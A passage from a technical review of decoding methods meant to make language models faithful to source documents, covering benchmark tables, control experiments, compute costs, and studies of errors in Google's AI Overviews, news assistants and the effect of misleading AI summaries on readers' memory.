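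A statement can be false even if its words appear in the document. The museum document contains both "four" and "12", so a static boost does not stop the model from giving the age limit as the exhibition's length. A static boost can also create errors. In the earlier example of "The Eiffel Tower stands in", the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.97 and "Leeds" 0.03. Only "Leeds" occurs in the document, so any boost above ln(0.97 / 0.03) ≈ 3.5 would make "Leeds" more probable than "Paris".

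The table averages results from three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Unlike NQ-Swap, NQ-Synth contains passages that agree with the model's memory.

| Decoder | CNN/Daily Mail, FactKB | XSum, FactKB | NQ-Synth, accuracy | NQ-Swap, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 96.1 | 37.3 | 54.3 | 51.2 |
| AdaCAD | 87.8 | 36.9 | 45.5 | 78.2 |
| Static boosting | 96.5 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 32.3 |
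| Context-aware boosting | 97.3 | 59.3 | 61.9 | 32.3 |
| Token-aware boosting | 96.1 | 47.3 | 65.8 | 26.4 |

Boosting did well on XSum and on passages that agreed with what the model had memorised, but far worse than the contrastive decoders on altered passages. This is consistent with its method, which raises the scores of the document's words without lowering the score of the memorised answer. The context-aware version was hardly better than a fixed boost.

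These comparisons omit ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much boosting improves a model. The rival methods may also have performed worse than they should have. COIECD scored 1.5% on NQ-Swap with the chat version of Llama 2 13B, although its developers had reported 68.3% on altered passages with Llama 2 13B. Human raters gave token-aware boosting a higher mean score for faithfulness (4.31 out of 5) than AdaCAD (4.03) or CAD (3.82), but half of the rated examples came from NQ-Swap, where token-aware boosting had by far the lowest accuracy of the three. The study does not explain the discrepancy.

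The token-aware version is also fragile. Removing similarity of meaning from the relevance score cut ROUGE-L for Llama 3 8B on CNN/Daily Mail from 35.8 to 4.5. Attention often concentrates on a few tokens, and without the similarity component those tokens probably received very large boosts.

### Decoders that may abstain

If the document lacks the answer, every candidate answer may be wrong, and the best choice is to decline. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, built this option into the token scores. Their method, contrastive decoding with abstention (CDA), combines logits from three prompts: the question alone, the question with the passage, and a prompt that tells the model to abstain if it doesn't know:

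z = w_without z_without + w_with z_with + (1 − w_without − w_with) z_abstain

The weights depend on how much more certain the model becomes when the real question or passage replaces a meaningless placeholder. Let r_with and r_without be the proportional falls in entropy with and without the passage. Then w_with = r_with² / (r_with + r_without), and w_without follows the same pattern. If the falls are 0.8 with the passage and 0.1 without it, the passage gets a weight of 0.71 and memory gets 0.01, leaving 0.28 for abstention. If both are 0.1, abstention gets 0.90.

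CDA treats the model's memory as a legitimate source. If the passage lacks the answer but the model knows it, the test requires the model to answer, even though that answer would be unfaithful if the user had asked only about the passage.

Kim and colleagues designed their test so that a quarter of the questions had no answer in either the model's memory or the passage. The percentages below are derived from their published scores for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions. Adaptive contrastive decoding (ACD) mixes the model's predictions with and without the passage according to their entropy, but it cannot abstain.

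| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with passage | 50.0 | 0.3 | 49.8 |
| CAD | 48.3 | 0.3 | 51.4 |
| Prompt that allows abstention | 38.4 | 18.9 | 42.7 |
| ACD | 62.4 | 0.1 | 37.5 |
| CDA | 52.3 | 15.2 | 32.5 |

CDA gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than simply permitting the model to abstain, but it still answered more than half of the unanswerable questions. Compared with ACD, it gave five fewer wrong answers and ten fewer correct ones per hundred questions. If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, CDA scores higher than ACD only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than two points.

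## Independent comparisons, control conditions and costs

In most of the trials described so far, teams tested their own decoders on tasks and against competing methods they chose. Other teams can get different results, as they did with CoCoA. A fair test also needs controls for side effects such as less random word choice or more copying, which can raise a faithfulness score whether or not the idea behind the decoder is right.

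### Multi-step questions with one retrieved paragraph

*An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents* (Murphy, Rizvi and colleagues, 2025) compared CAD, DoLa and DeCoRe on two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Two of the researchers had helped to design DeCoRe, so the comparison is independent only for CAD and DoLa. The team ran each decoder with its default settings on 500 questions from each of three sets, in which every question requires facts from more than one place.

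In the simpler arrangement, a search engine returned one paragraph per question and the model answered from it. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model and question set | Ordinary | CAD | DoLa | DeCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, HotpotQA | 27.0 | 21.7 | 20.2 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2 7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 21.0 | 12.2 | 12.6 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2 7B, MuSiQue | 9.5 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 39.5 | 37.8 | 39.9 | 40.0 |
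| Llama 3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 35.7 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 35.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, MuSiQue | 15.0 | 13.4 | 14.9 | 15.1 |

CAD lowered the score in all six comparisons. DoLa and DeCoRe also made Qwen2 worse, but hardly affected Llama 3. (The second row is identical to the published exact-match scores, so it may not be F1, but CAD lost ground on that measure too.)

Poor retrieval probably explains much of the loss. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer for only 28% of HotpotQA questions, 19% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 8% of MuSiQue questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen2 gave more exact answers without a paragraph (23.4%) than with one (21.0%). If the paragraph lacks the answer, a decoder that favours the paragraph's wording can easily replace a correct answer from the model's memory with an irrelevant name.

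These scores measure whether the answer was right, not whether the paragraph supported it. A model that used only the paragraph would have had to decline most of the questions and scored zero on those. The results are therefore good evidence that CAD lowers accuracy when the search is poor, but they don't show that it makes answers less faithful.

### Search agents that finish more often

In the second arrangement, the model could search repeatedly. At each step it wrote a thought, issued a search and read the result, until it answered with a "finish" command. The table gives F1, with the percentage of attempts that reached "finish" in brackets.

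| Model and question set | Ordinary | CAD | DoLa | DeCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, HotpotQA | 19.5 (47.9) | 28.5 (74.5) | 32.6 (68.2) | 26.7 (68.2) |
| Qwen2 7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 43.1 (63.8) | 51.8 (82.3) | 42.4 (68.7) | 49.3 (74.1) |
| Qwen2 7B, MuSiQue | 10.3 (50.3) | 11.3 (67.6) | 11.9 (49.6) | 12.0 (65.1) |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 34.7 (62.2) | 27.0 (50.6) | 35.7 (62.6) | 29.8 (54.4) |
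| Llama 3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 54.6 (85.6) | 51.4 (81.0) | 55.1 (85.6) | 46.1 (85.7) |
| Llama 3 8B, MuSiQue | 11.7 (36.4) | 11.2 (44.4) | 11.5 (36.1) | 12.2 (39.3) |

Murphy and colleagues point out that at least one of the three decoders beat ordinary decoding in every row. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if all four methods were equally good, at least one of the three would beat ordinary decoding in all six rows by chance with probability 0.75⁶, or 18%. For Llama 3, the best gain was one point, while CAD lowered its score on HotpotQA by nearly eight points.

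Qwen2's gains are larger, but part of them comes from completing the required format more often. With ordinary decoding, more than half of its HotpotQA attempts did not reach a "finish" command. If unfinished attempts scored zero, its finished ones averaged 40.7 (the overall score of 19.5 divided by the 0.479 share that finished), compared with 38.3 with CAD and 47.8 with DoLa. CAD's whole gain on HotpotQA could therefore come from finishing more often, and so could about 8 of DoLa's 13 points. CAD's average per finished attempt was below that of ordinary decoding in all six rows. However, the extra attempts that CAD finished may have been on harder questions, which would lower its average even if CAD did not make answers worse.

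CAD did correct some misreadings. In one case, Qwen2 had to find the paternal grandfather of Pepin of Herstal, a Frankish ruler. With ordinary decoding, it named Pepin's father, Ansegisel, and never wrote the "finish" command. With CAD, it identified Ansegisel's father as the person to find and searched for him.

DoLa and SLED have also been tested independently on a task without a source document. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* measured how often nine models invented the names of software packages when writing code. Both methods helped modestly in some cases and made results worse in others, as DoLa did with Qwen2.5-Coder.

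### Greedy decoding as a baseline

For summaries, Shi and colleagues compared context-aware decoding (CAD) only with top-p sampling. CAD's formula also sharpens the distribution, so it picks unlikely words less often even when the contrast between predictions with and without the source text supplies no useful information.

Suppose a summary involves ten choices, each between a faithful token with probability 0.8 and an unfaithful one with probability 0.2, and that without the document the model gives the two tokens equal probabilities. CAD at α = 0.5 raises the odds of the faithful token from 4 to 4^1.5 = 8, and its probability to 8/9. Sampling picks the faithful token all ten times in 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of summaries without CAD and (8/9)¹⁰ = 31% with it. Greedy decoding without CAD picks it every time, and needs one prediction per token where CAD needs two.

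If we compared only sampling with and without CAD, CAD would appear to nearly triple the number of faithful summaries here. Xu repeated the news trials on other models but used sampling throughout, so the replication also lacks a comparison with decoding that doesn't use sampling.

Later trials comparing CAD with greedy decoding had mixed results. In the DeCoRe trial, CAD clearly beat greedy decoding on XSum. In the AdaCAD trial, CAD scored slightly below greedy decoding on both news datasets with Llama 3 70B, but well above it on TofuEval's conversations.

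The most useful comparison, in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and Lin, 2025), covers top-p sampling, greedy decoding and CAD. Llama 2 7B replied to users from a supplied passage, and a trained judge checked the replies. On the FaithDial conversations, the judge passed 79.7% of replies with top-p sampling, 86.9% with greedy decoding and 90.4% with CAD. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding therefore accounted for two thirds of the difference between sampling and CAD on FaithDial, and about three quarters on a second set, HalluDial.

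The pattern was stronger on a set of summaries. Accuracy was 49.5% with a form of top-p sampling designed for factual text, 56.3% with greedy decoding, 57.4% with CAD and 58.1% with beam search, which has no contrastive step.

### Random noise in place of the contrast

The most thorough controls so far come from studies of models that describe images. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines decoders that contrast a normal prediction with a deliberately weakened one. To weaken the prediction, one decoder adds noise to the image and another keeps only the image's least informative parts. Both use the plausibility limit, which removes tokens far less probable than the most probable one. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an object absent from the image.

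| Decoder | LLaVA 1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with a noisy image | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with the least informative parts | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the plausibility limit, no contrast | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding beat both contrastive methods on every model. For Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, using the plausibility limit alone also worked better than combining it with a contrast. The limit makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding, which can explain gains over plain sampling.

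The researchers then replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size. On LLaVA, the error rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4% for the noisy-image method and stayed about the same for the other method. The random numbers were small, so this condition was probably close to using the limit alone. On every model, the noisy-image contrast raised the scores of objects that the models invented more often than it lowered them.

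On yes/no questions about whether an object was present, adding a single constant to every answer's score worked better than any of the contrasts. The contrasts seemed mainly to move the threshold for answering "yes", without separating right answers from wrong ones. The weakened predictions still contained most of the information about which objects were present, so subtracting them removed much of the useful signal.

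This is a reason to check text decoders for the same failure, but it doesn't prove that they have it. CAD removes the document completely for its second prediction, so that prediction can't contain information that only the document supplies. Random noise also couldn't explain CAD's large gains over greedy decoding on altered passages, because a model is very unlikely to produce one particular swapped-in name by chance.

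Results on summarisation are more open to doubt, because many different changes to the text can raise a faithfulness score. The closest result to the noise experiment comes from the DeCoRe trial, where masking random heads produced about two thirds of the gain on XSum. No text-only study appears to have the full set of controls. Such a study would compare CAD with greedy decoding, a lower temperature and random changes of matched size on the same documents, and people would label the summaries.

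### Copying and responsiveness

A decoder can also become more faithful by copying from the source. Yang and colleagues measured this with two older statistics. Coverage is the share of the output's words that come from the source, and density reflects the length of the copied runs. Their rewording score is coverage divided by the square root of density, so it falls when a reply copies long stretches of the source. They also measured how closely each reply fitted the conversation. The table shows results on FaithDial for greedy decoding and then CAD.

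| Model | Judged faithful | Fit with conversation | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 86.9 → 90.4 | 57.3 → 52.8 | 30.0 → 21.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 89.8 → 91.2 | 59.5 → 58.3 | 41.3 → 35.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2 → 93.3 | 53.4 → 50.5 | 34.2 → 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.5 → 91.4 | 52.4 → 48.5 | 37.6 → 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 → 92.8 | 55.7 → 52.6 | 40.5 → 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.9 → 91.9 | 53.6 → 52.8 | 39.3 → 36.5 |

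CAD made replies fit the conversation less well and copy more on all six models, while faithfulness improved by between 0 and 3.5 points. In one conversation, the reply from greedy decoding wrongly said that a song Madonna had covered was originally hers. CAD avoided this mistake by copying the passage, but its reply did not answer the user.

Yang and colleagues' own decoder, CoDe, mixes the predictions with and without the passage instead of contrasting them. When the two agree and are equally confident, the prediction with the passage gets three quarters of the weight, and its share rises as they diverge. The decoder then reranks the most likely tokens by their similarity to the passage and their attention to it. On Llama 2 7B, CoDe matched CAD on faithfulness with much less copying, and human raters preferred its replies to CAD's for creativity by 5.5 to 1. Mixing alone did not achieve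 this, since the judge passed only 85.5% of replies without the reranking, fewer than with greedy decoding.

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) built a control to measure how much copying alone can improve faithfulness. They sorted Gigaword's training headlines into four groups by coverage and trained a separate BART model on each group, using no method for improving faithfulness. Three crowd workers rated each of 200 outputs per model.

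| System | Coverage | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the least copied quarter | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Trained on the second quarter | 60.6 | 79.5 |
| Trained on the third quarter | 73.6 | 86.7 |
| Trained on the most copied quarter | 86.9 | 89.2 |
| Trained on everything | 76.1 | 83.3 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 |

Loss truncation, Kang and Hashimoto's method of ignoring the training examples with the highest loss, beat the ordinary system by nearly four points but also copied more. A straight line between the third and fourth groups gives 87.8% at the same coverage, slightly above loss truncation. Ladhak and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement from such methods comes from copying.

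However, their control may not isolate the effect of copying. References with high coverage also contain fewer unsupported details, so the third and fourth groups also had cleaner training data. The ordinary system fell almost four points below the line at its own level of coverage, a difference that copying cannot explain. Loss truncation may have closed most of that gap by discarding flawed references, as its designers intended.

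Summaries can be faithful without heavy copying. When Ladhak and colleagues used human ratings to pick the least copied faithful headline from the four systems, 98% of the selected headlines were faithful, with coverage of only 63.6%. High coverage also doesn't guarantee faithfulness. "Gustave Eiffel's company will open an exhibition about the Eiffel Tower on 3 March" takes every word from the museum document but is wrong.

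Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, found that RAGTruth responses with more copied text contained fewer unsupported statements, and trained a model to copy. Copying suits readers who need to know exactly what a contract or medical guideline contains, but it is less suitable for a conversation or for a summary that has to condense a long argument.

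### Time, memory and access

Xu calculated how much extra computation CAD requires. Ordinary decoding processes the document, the question and the output once each, while CAD processes the document once and the question and output twice. With a 1,000-token document, a 20-token question and a 100-token summary, CAD processes 1,240 tokens instead of 1,120, or 11% more.

The delay is much longer than this suggests. In Xu's test the time per token rose by 83%, because the program made the two predictions one after the other. Each requires a full pass through the model, however short the prompt. Making both at once saves time but uses more memory.

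A model also stores intermediate results for every token it has read, and CAD and DeCoRe each need a second store for their second prediction. CAD's second store covers only the question and the output, which total 120 tokens in the example. DeCoRe's is full length because its second prediction also includes the document.

Tao and Agrawal report that NWCAD takes between 0.88 and 1.01 times as long per token as the decoders it builds on. Those decoders already make two predictions per token, so NWCAD can still be slower than ordinary decoding. If CAD takes 1.83 times as long as ordinary decoding, as in Xu's test, NWCAD would take about 1.6 times as long even at the 0.88 ratio. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different hardware and models.

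Huang reviews 116 works on methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, and distinguishes the access a method requires from the preparation it takes. The table combines those distinctions with details from the trials. It includes chain-of-verification, in which a model writes questions to check its own draft and then revises the draft.

| Method | Access required | Extra work for each answer | Choices to make beforehand |
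|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | Scores for the whole vocabulary | Second prediction, without the document | Contrast strength |
| NWCAD | Scores for the whole vocabulary | Second prediction, without the document | Three thresholds |
| DoLa | Predictions from earlier layers | 1% to 8% more time per token | Range of layers |
| DeCoRe | Attention heads | Second prediction, with heads masked | Which heads to mask, and how many |
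| Chain-of-verification | Text only | Checking questions and a revised answer | Wording of the prompts |

Many commercial services withhold the scores that decoding methods need, so their customers can use only methods that work on text alone. Chain-of-verification is one such method, but Huang notes that the model checks its draft with the same knowledge it used to write it.

Tuning adds work that published timings rarely include. Of the 44 core studies in the review, 12 needed examples to set a threshold, choose layers or estimate some other quantity. Tao and Agrawal chose NWCAD's thresholds on Llama 3.1 8B and kept them for the other models, though they acknowledge that other models or subjects may need different values. Default settings may have disadvantaged some decoders in the trial by Murphy and colleagues, although someone installing a decoder without labelled examples would start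 from the same settings.

Huang argues that comparisons should allow each method the same number of tokens or the same amount of time, since a method that can revisit its mistakes has chances to correct them that a single pass lacks. By that standard, CAD should be compared with other options that take nearly twice as long as ordinary decoding, such as running a larger model or generating two answers and checking both.

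### Prompting and training

Few studies compare decoding methods with prompting or training on the same task. CDA, a decoding method that lets the model abstain, gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than a prompt that only allowed abstention, but the prompt needs much less computation and works with any language model service.

In Xu's results, general instruction training also raised faithfulness scores, and it can be combined with CAD. CAD raised the FactKB score of the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B from 93.1 to 95.6 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 55.7 to 63.4 on XSum. It made no difference on PubMedQA, where the model already scored 97.5, and lowered the score on Debatepedia from 42.6 to 41.6. The baseline was again sampling, so greedy decoding might have produced some of the gains on news.

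Training specifically for faithfulness can have a large effect. He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, gave models a list of short claims and asked for a text that contained all of them and nothing else. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of texts, one written from a full list and one from a list with some claims removed. Each text was the preferred answer for its own list and the rejected answer for the other, so the model had to pay attention to which claims it had received. The average F1 rose from 69.1% to 91.0%. On tasks that allowed the model to leave claims out, the share of its claims supported by the list rose from 73.6% to 93.3%.

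The scoring is stricter than the usual definition of faithfulness, because a claim passes only if it means the same as one on the list, so even a valid inference counts as an error. He and colleagues report that leading models of the time hallucinated in over 70% of texts that had to include every claim, but this figure includes texts whose only fault was an omission. On the tasks that allowed omissions, at least 30% of texts contained a claim that failed the check.

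## Errors observed in deployed summarisers and answer engines

In trials of decoding methods, researchers usually supplied the source document. A search engine or chatbot that answers questions from the web has to find its own sources, and its users rarely know which pages it read. Researchers study these products by asking them questions and comparing the answers with the pages they cite. This can measure how often people who ask similar questions will encounter an error. Outsiders usually can't determine the cause, because they can't see the full prompt or the token probabilities.

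Product studies often combine three failures in one error rate, although a decoder that favours the retrieved page would affect each of them differently.

| Failure | Faithful to the page? | Likely effect of favouring the page |
|---|---|---|
| The search found an unsuitable page. | Often yes | The wrong answer becomes more likely. |
| The model misread a suitable page. | No, usually an intrinsic error | It helps if the mistake came from memory, and otherwise may reinforce it. |
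| The model added something. | No, an extrinsic error | It removes some additions that came from memory. |

### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are short answers that Google's Gemini model writes from web pages and shows above the ordinary search results, with links. Google has said they "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". To test this, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into single claims and compared 98,020 of these claims with the text of the pages each overview cited.

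| Verdict | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, explicitly or in broader terms | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS. |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. (The pages described a loop around it, without entering orbit.) |
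| The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024. (One page gave 2023.) |

Nearly one claim in nine failed the check. Additions outnumbered contradictions by 2.6 to 1. The last row is harder to classify because one of the cited pages supports the claim. Excluding that row lowers the failure rate to 9.6%.

The true rate of unsupported claims could be much lower, because Xu and colleagues did not collect posts from social media and video sites, which many overviews cite. If those posts supported every claim counted as contradicted or unmentioned in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some claims from weather searches were also wrongly counted as unsupported, because forecasts had changed by the time the researchers saved the pages.

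The rate of unsupported claims could also be somewhat higher. Two annotators rechecked 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98, but only 20 of the 100 concerned claims that Grok had classed as explicitly supported, which make up 85% of the total. Grok overstated the support for one of those 20. If one in 20 claims in the whole class were unsupported, the overall rate would be about 15%. The error may have been milder, such as classing loose support as explicit.

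An average overview contained 13 claims, and 58% of overviews had at least one that failed. If the 11% of claims that failed were spread at random, 78% of overviews (1 − 0.89¹³) would have had at least one, so the failures must cluster in certain overviews. A poor set of pages or a difficult topic could cause many claims in the same overview to fail.

The check can't detect the first failure in the table, because an overview that accurately repeats an unsuitable page passes. Xu and colleagues therefore scored the credibility of the cited websites separately, on a scale from 0 to 1. The cited websites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all links on the first page of results, though the top three results scored slightly higher than the cited websites. Credibility had little relation to whether the claims matched the pages, so better sources alone would probably not remove most of the unsupported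 claims.

### Health questions

A later study of the same product, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), found a much higher failure rate. In September 2026, the researchers sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations for which physicians had written marking criteria. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions. The researchers estimated that the cited page supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation, so about 43% lacked support. In the spring study, about 5% of health claims failed.

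The two figures come from very different tests:

- HealthBench questions are long, with a median of 31 words, and often include personal details. The spring study used trending searches, only 74 of which produced a health overview.
- Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement against the pages cited for it, while the spring study accepted support from any page in the overview. A true statement with a misplaced link would fail the first check and could pass the second.
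- The judge was HallOumi, a small model trained to verify claims. It agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements the coders found support that it had missed. The 56.7% includes a correction for such mistakes, but a correction based on so few statements would be imprecise.

The difference is therefore poor evidence that overviews became less faithful between April and September. Another 20.8% of all statements in the health overviews were factual claims with no citation, and both percentages of supported statements exclude these claims. Overviews that cited nothing were more common for questions that the researchers classed as high-risk (17.6%) than for low-risk questions (6.4%).

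In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor for a child who had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages. This is an addition, and it might have come from the model's training data or from a page that the overview didn't cite.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 mark the overviews against the physicians' criteria. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. For some questions, the physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions included it. Accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the statements, so the support rate is a poor guide to whether the medical advice is safe.

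### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, produced *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers about the news from the free versions of four assistants. The table shows the percentage of answers with a significant problem. The answers date from May and June 2025, when ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Gemini used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these rates don't describe current products.

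| Assistant | Any significant problem | Problem with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |
| All four | 45 | 31 |

The 45% figure includes answers with no links, answers that presented opinion as fact and answers that lacked necessary context, so it is not a hallucination rate. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers, and the four assistants were within four percentage points of each other on this measure.

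Gemini's high total came mostly from problems with sources. In 42% of its answers it gave no link to a specific page, and in 54% it made incorrect or unverifiable statements about its sources, often crediting a broadcaster without linking to it. Every question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which the EBU suggests may have prompted the false credits. These may be less common when people ask without such a request.

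Direct quotations are the study's clearest measure of faithfulness because journalists can compare them with the source word for word. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12% had significant errors in those quotations.

The journalists' examples include all three failures. Copilot answered a question about bird flu by reporting that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The answer seems to have followed its source, so the error was the choice of an article almost 20 years old. ChatGPT misread a suitable page when it quoted Volodymyr Zelensky as calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair". The cited page correctly attributed the words to a minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. Perplexity added quotations from the union and the city council to its explanation of a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, and the journalists could not find them in the cited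 articles or anywhere else.

Small changes in wording were especially serious in answers about the law. Gemini generated the claim that a change in British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the change banned their sale and supply. Perplexity generated the claim that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it.

The answer alone doesn't show what caused some other errors. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. The error may have come from an outdated page or from the model's training data. Someone with access to the system could test this by asking again with a page about Leo XIV in the prompt. If the error disappeared, the search was probably at fault. If it persisted,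 the model was probably relying on its training data despite the page, and a change in decoding might help.

The BBC had done a similar study of its own content using answers from December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% (of 362 answers) to 37% (of 237). The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, a difference that could be due to chance. The BBC also switched some assistants from paid to free versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate improvements in the models.

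The judges worked for organisations with a stake in the result. CBC/Radio-Canada, for instance, was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time. Many of the errors are easy to verify, such as a wrong name for the pope, but a judge's attitude can more easily affect ratings of context and tone.

### Why product rates differ from benchmark rates

The rates above are far higher than the lowest rates on Vectara's original summarisation test, which were below 1%. That test supplied the article, so the model could not retrieve the wrong page. An answer engine may have to combine several pages that differ in date and reliability. It also receives questions that its pages don't answer, and it seldom declines. The four news assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

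The choice of questions affects the measured error rate as much as the choice of product. Excluding problems with sources, 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. A study with more questions like the one about a trade war would report a much higher rate for the same assistants.

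The error rate also depends on whether claims or whole answers are counted. The same AI Overviews have an error rate of 11% per claim and 58% per answer, and only the per-answer rate is comparable with benchmarks that score whole responses, such as FACTS Grounding.

None of these rates predicts how much a new decoder would help. Even the 7.0% of claims that no cited page mentioned could include facts from training, guesses and material from uncited pages, and outsiders don't know which decoding method the product already uses. A company could measure the benefit by running two decoders on the same retrieved pages, showing their answers to similar users, and having people check both sets.

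### Readers' memory after a misleading summary

An error matters less if readers notice it. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested whether people would remember an event accurately after reading a summary that misdescribed it. A 25-second animated video showed the event, in which a car approaches a junction and hits a pedestrian, with a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other.

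SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a study in which researchers had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarise two videos. It reports that 19 of the 20 summaries didn't mention the collision, and 60% added things that were not in the video. These figures don't measure document summarisation, because the models had to interpret moving images first. The prompt also required at least 300 words about a very short clip, which may have encouraged padding.

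In the memory experiment, 328 people watched one of the videos and read a summary of it one or two days later. The researchers had edited some summaries to name the wrong sign. When asked to choose between the two signs, 83.6% of people who had read an accurate summary were right, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. Guessing would give 50%, so some people must have adopted the summary's version. Nearly all participants (96.6%) correctly remembered whether it was day or night, so they had not forgotten the whole scene.

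The gap of 39 points probably overstates the harm, because an accurate summary can also remind people of a sign they had forgotten. Without a group that read nothing about the sign, this benefit is hard to separate from the harm. Telling readers that a machine had written the summary did not protect them, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Participants also had to answer from memory, whereas someone with the source document can look up the disputed detail.

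In an earlier experiment, *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues showed 180 people a written article and then assigned them to one of five conditions, including an honest summary, a misleading summary and no further information. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that the misleading summary produced slightly more false memories, but the difference could have been due to chance. A conversation with a misleading chatbot had a stronger effect. With an average of only 36 people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the summary, so it is unclear how far the result for videos applies to documents.
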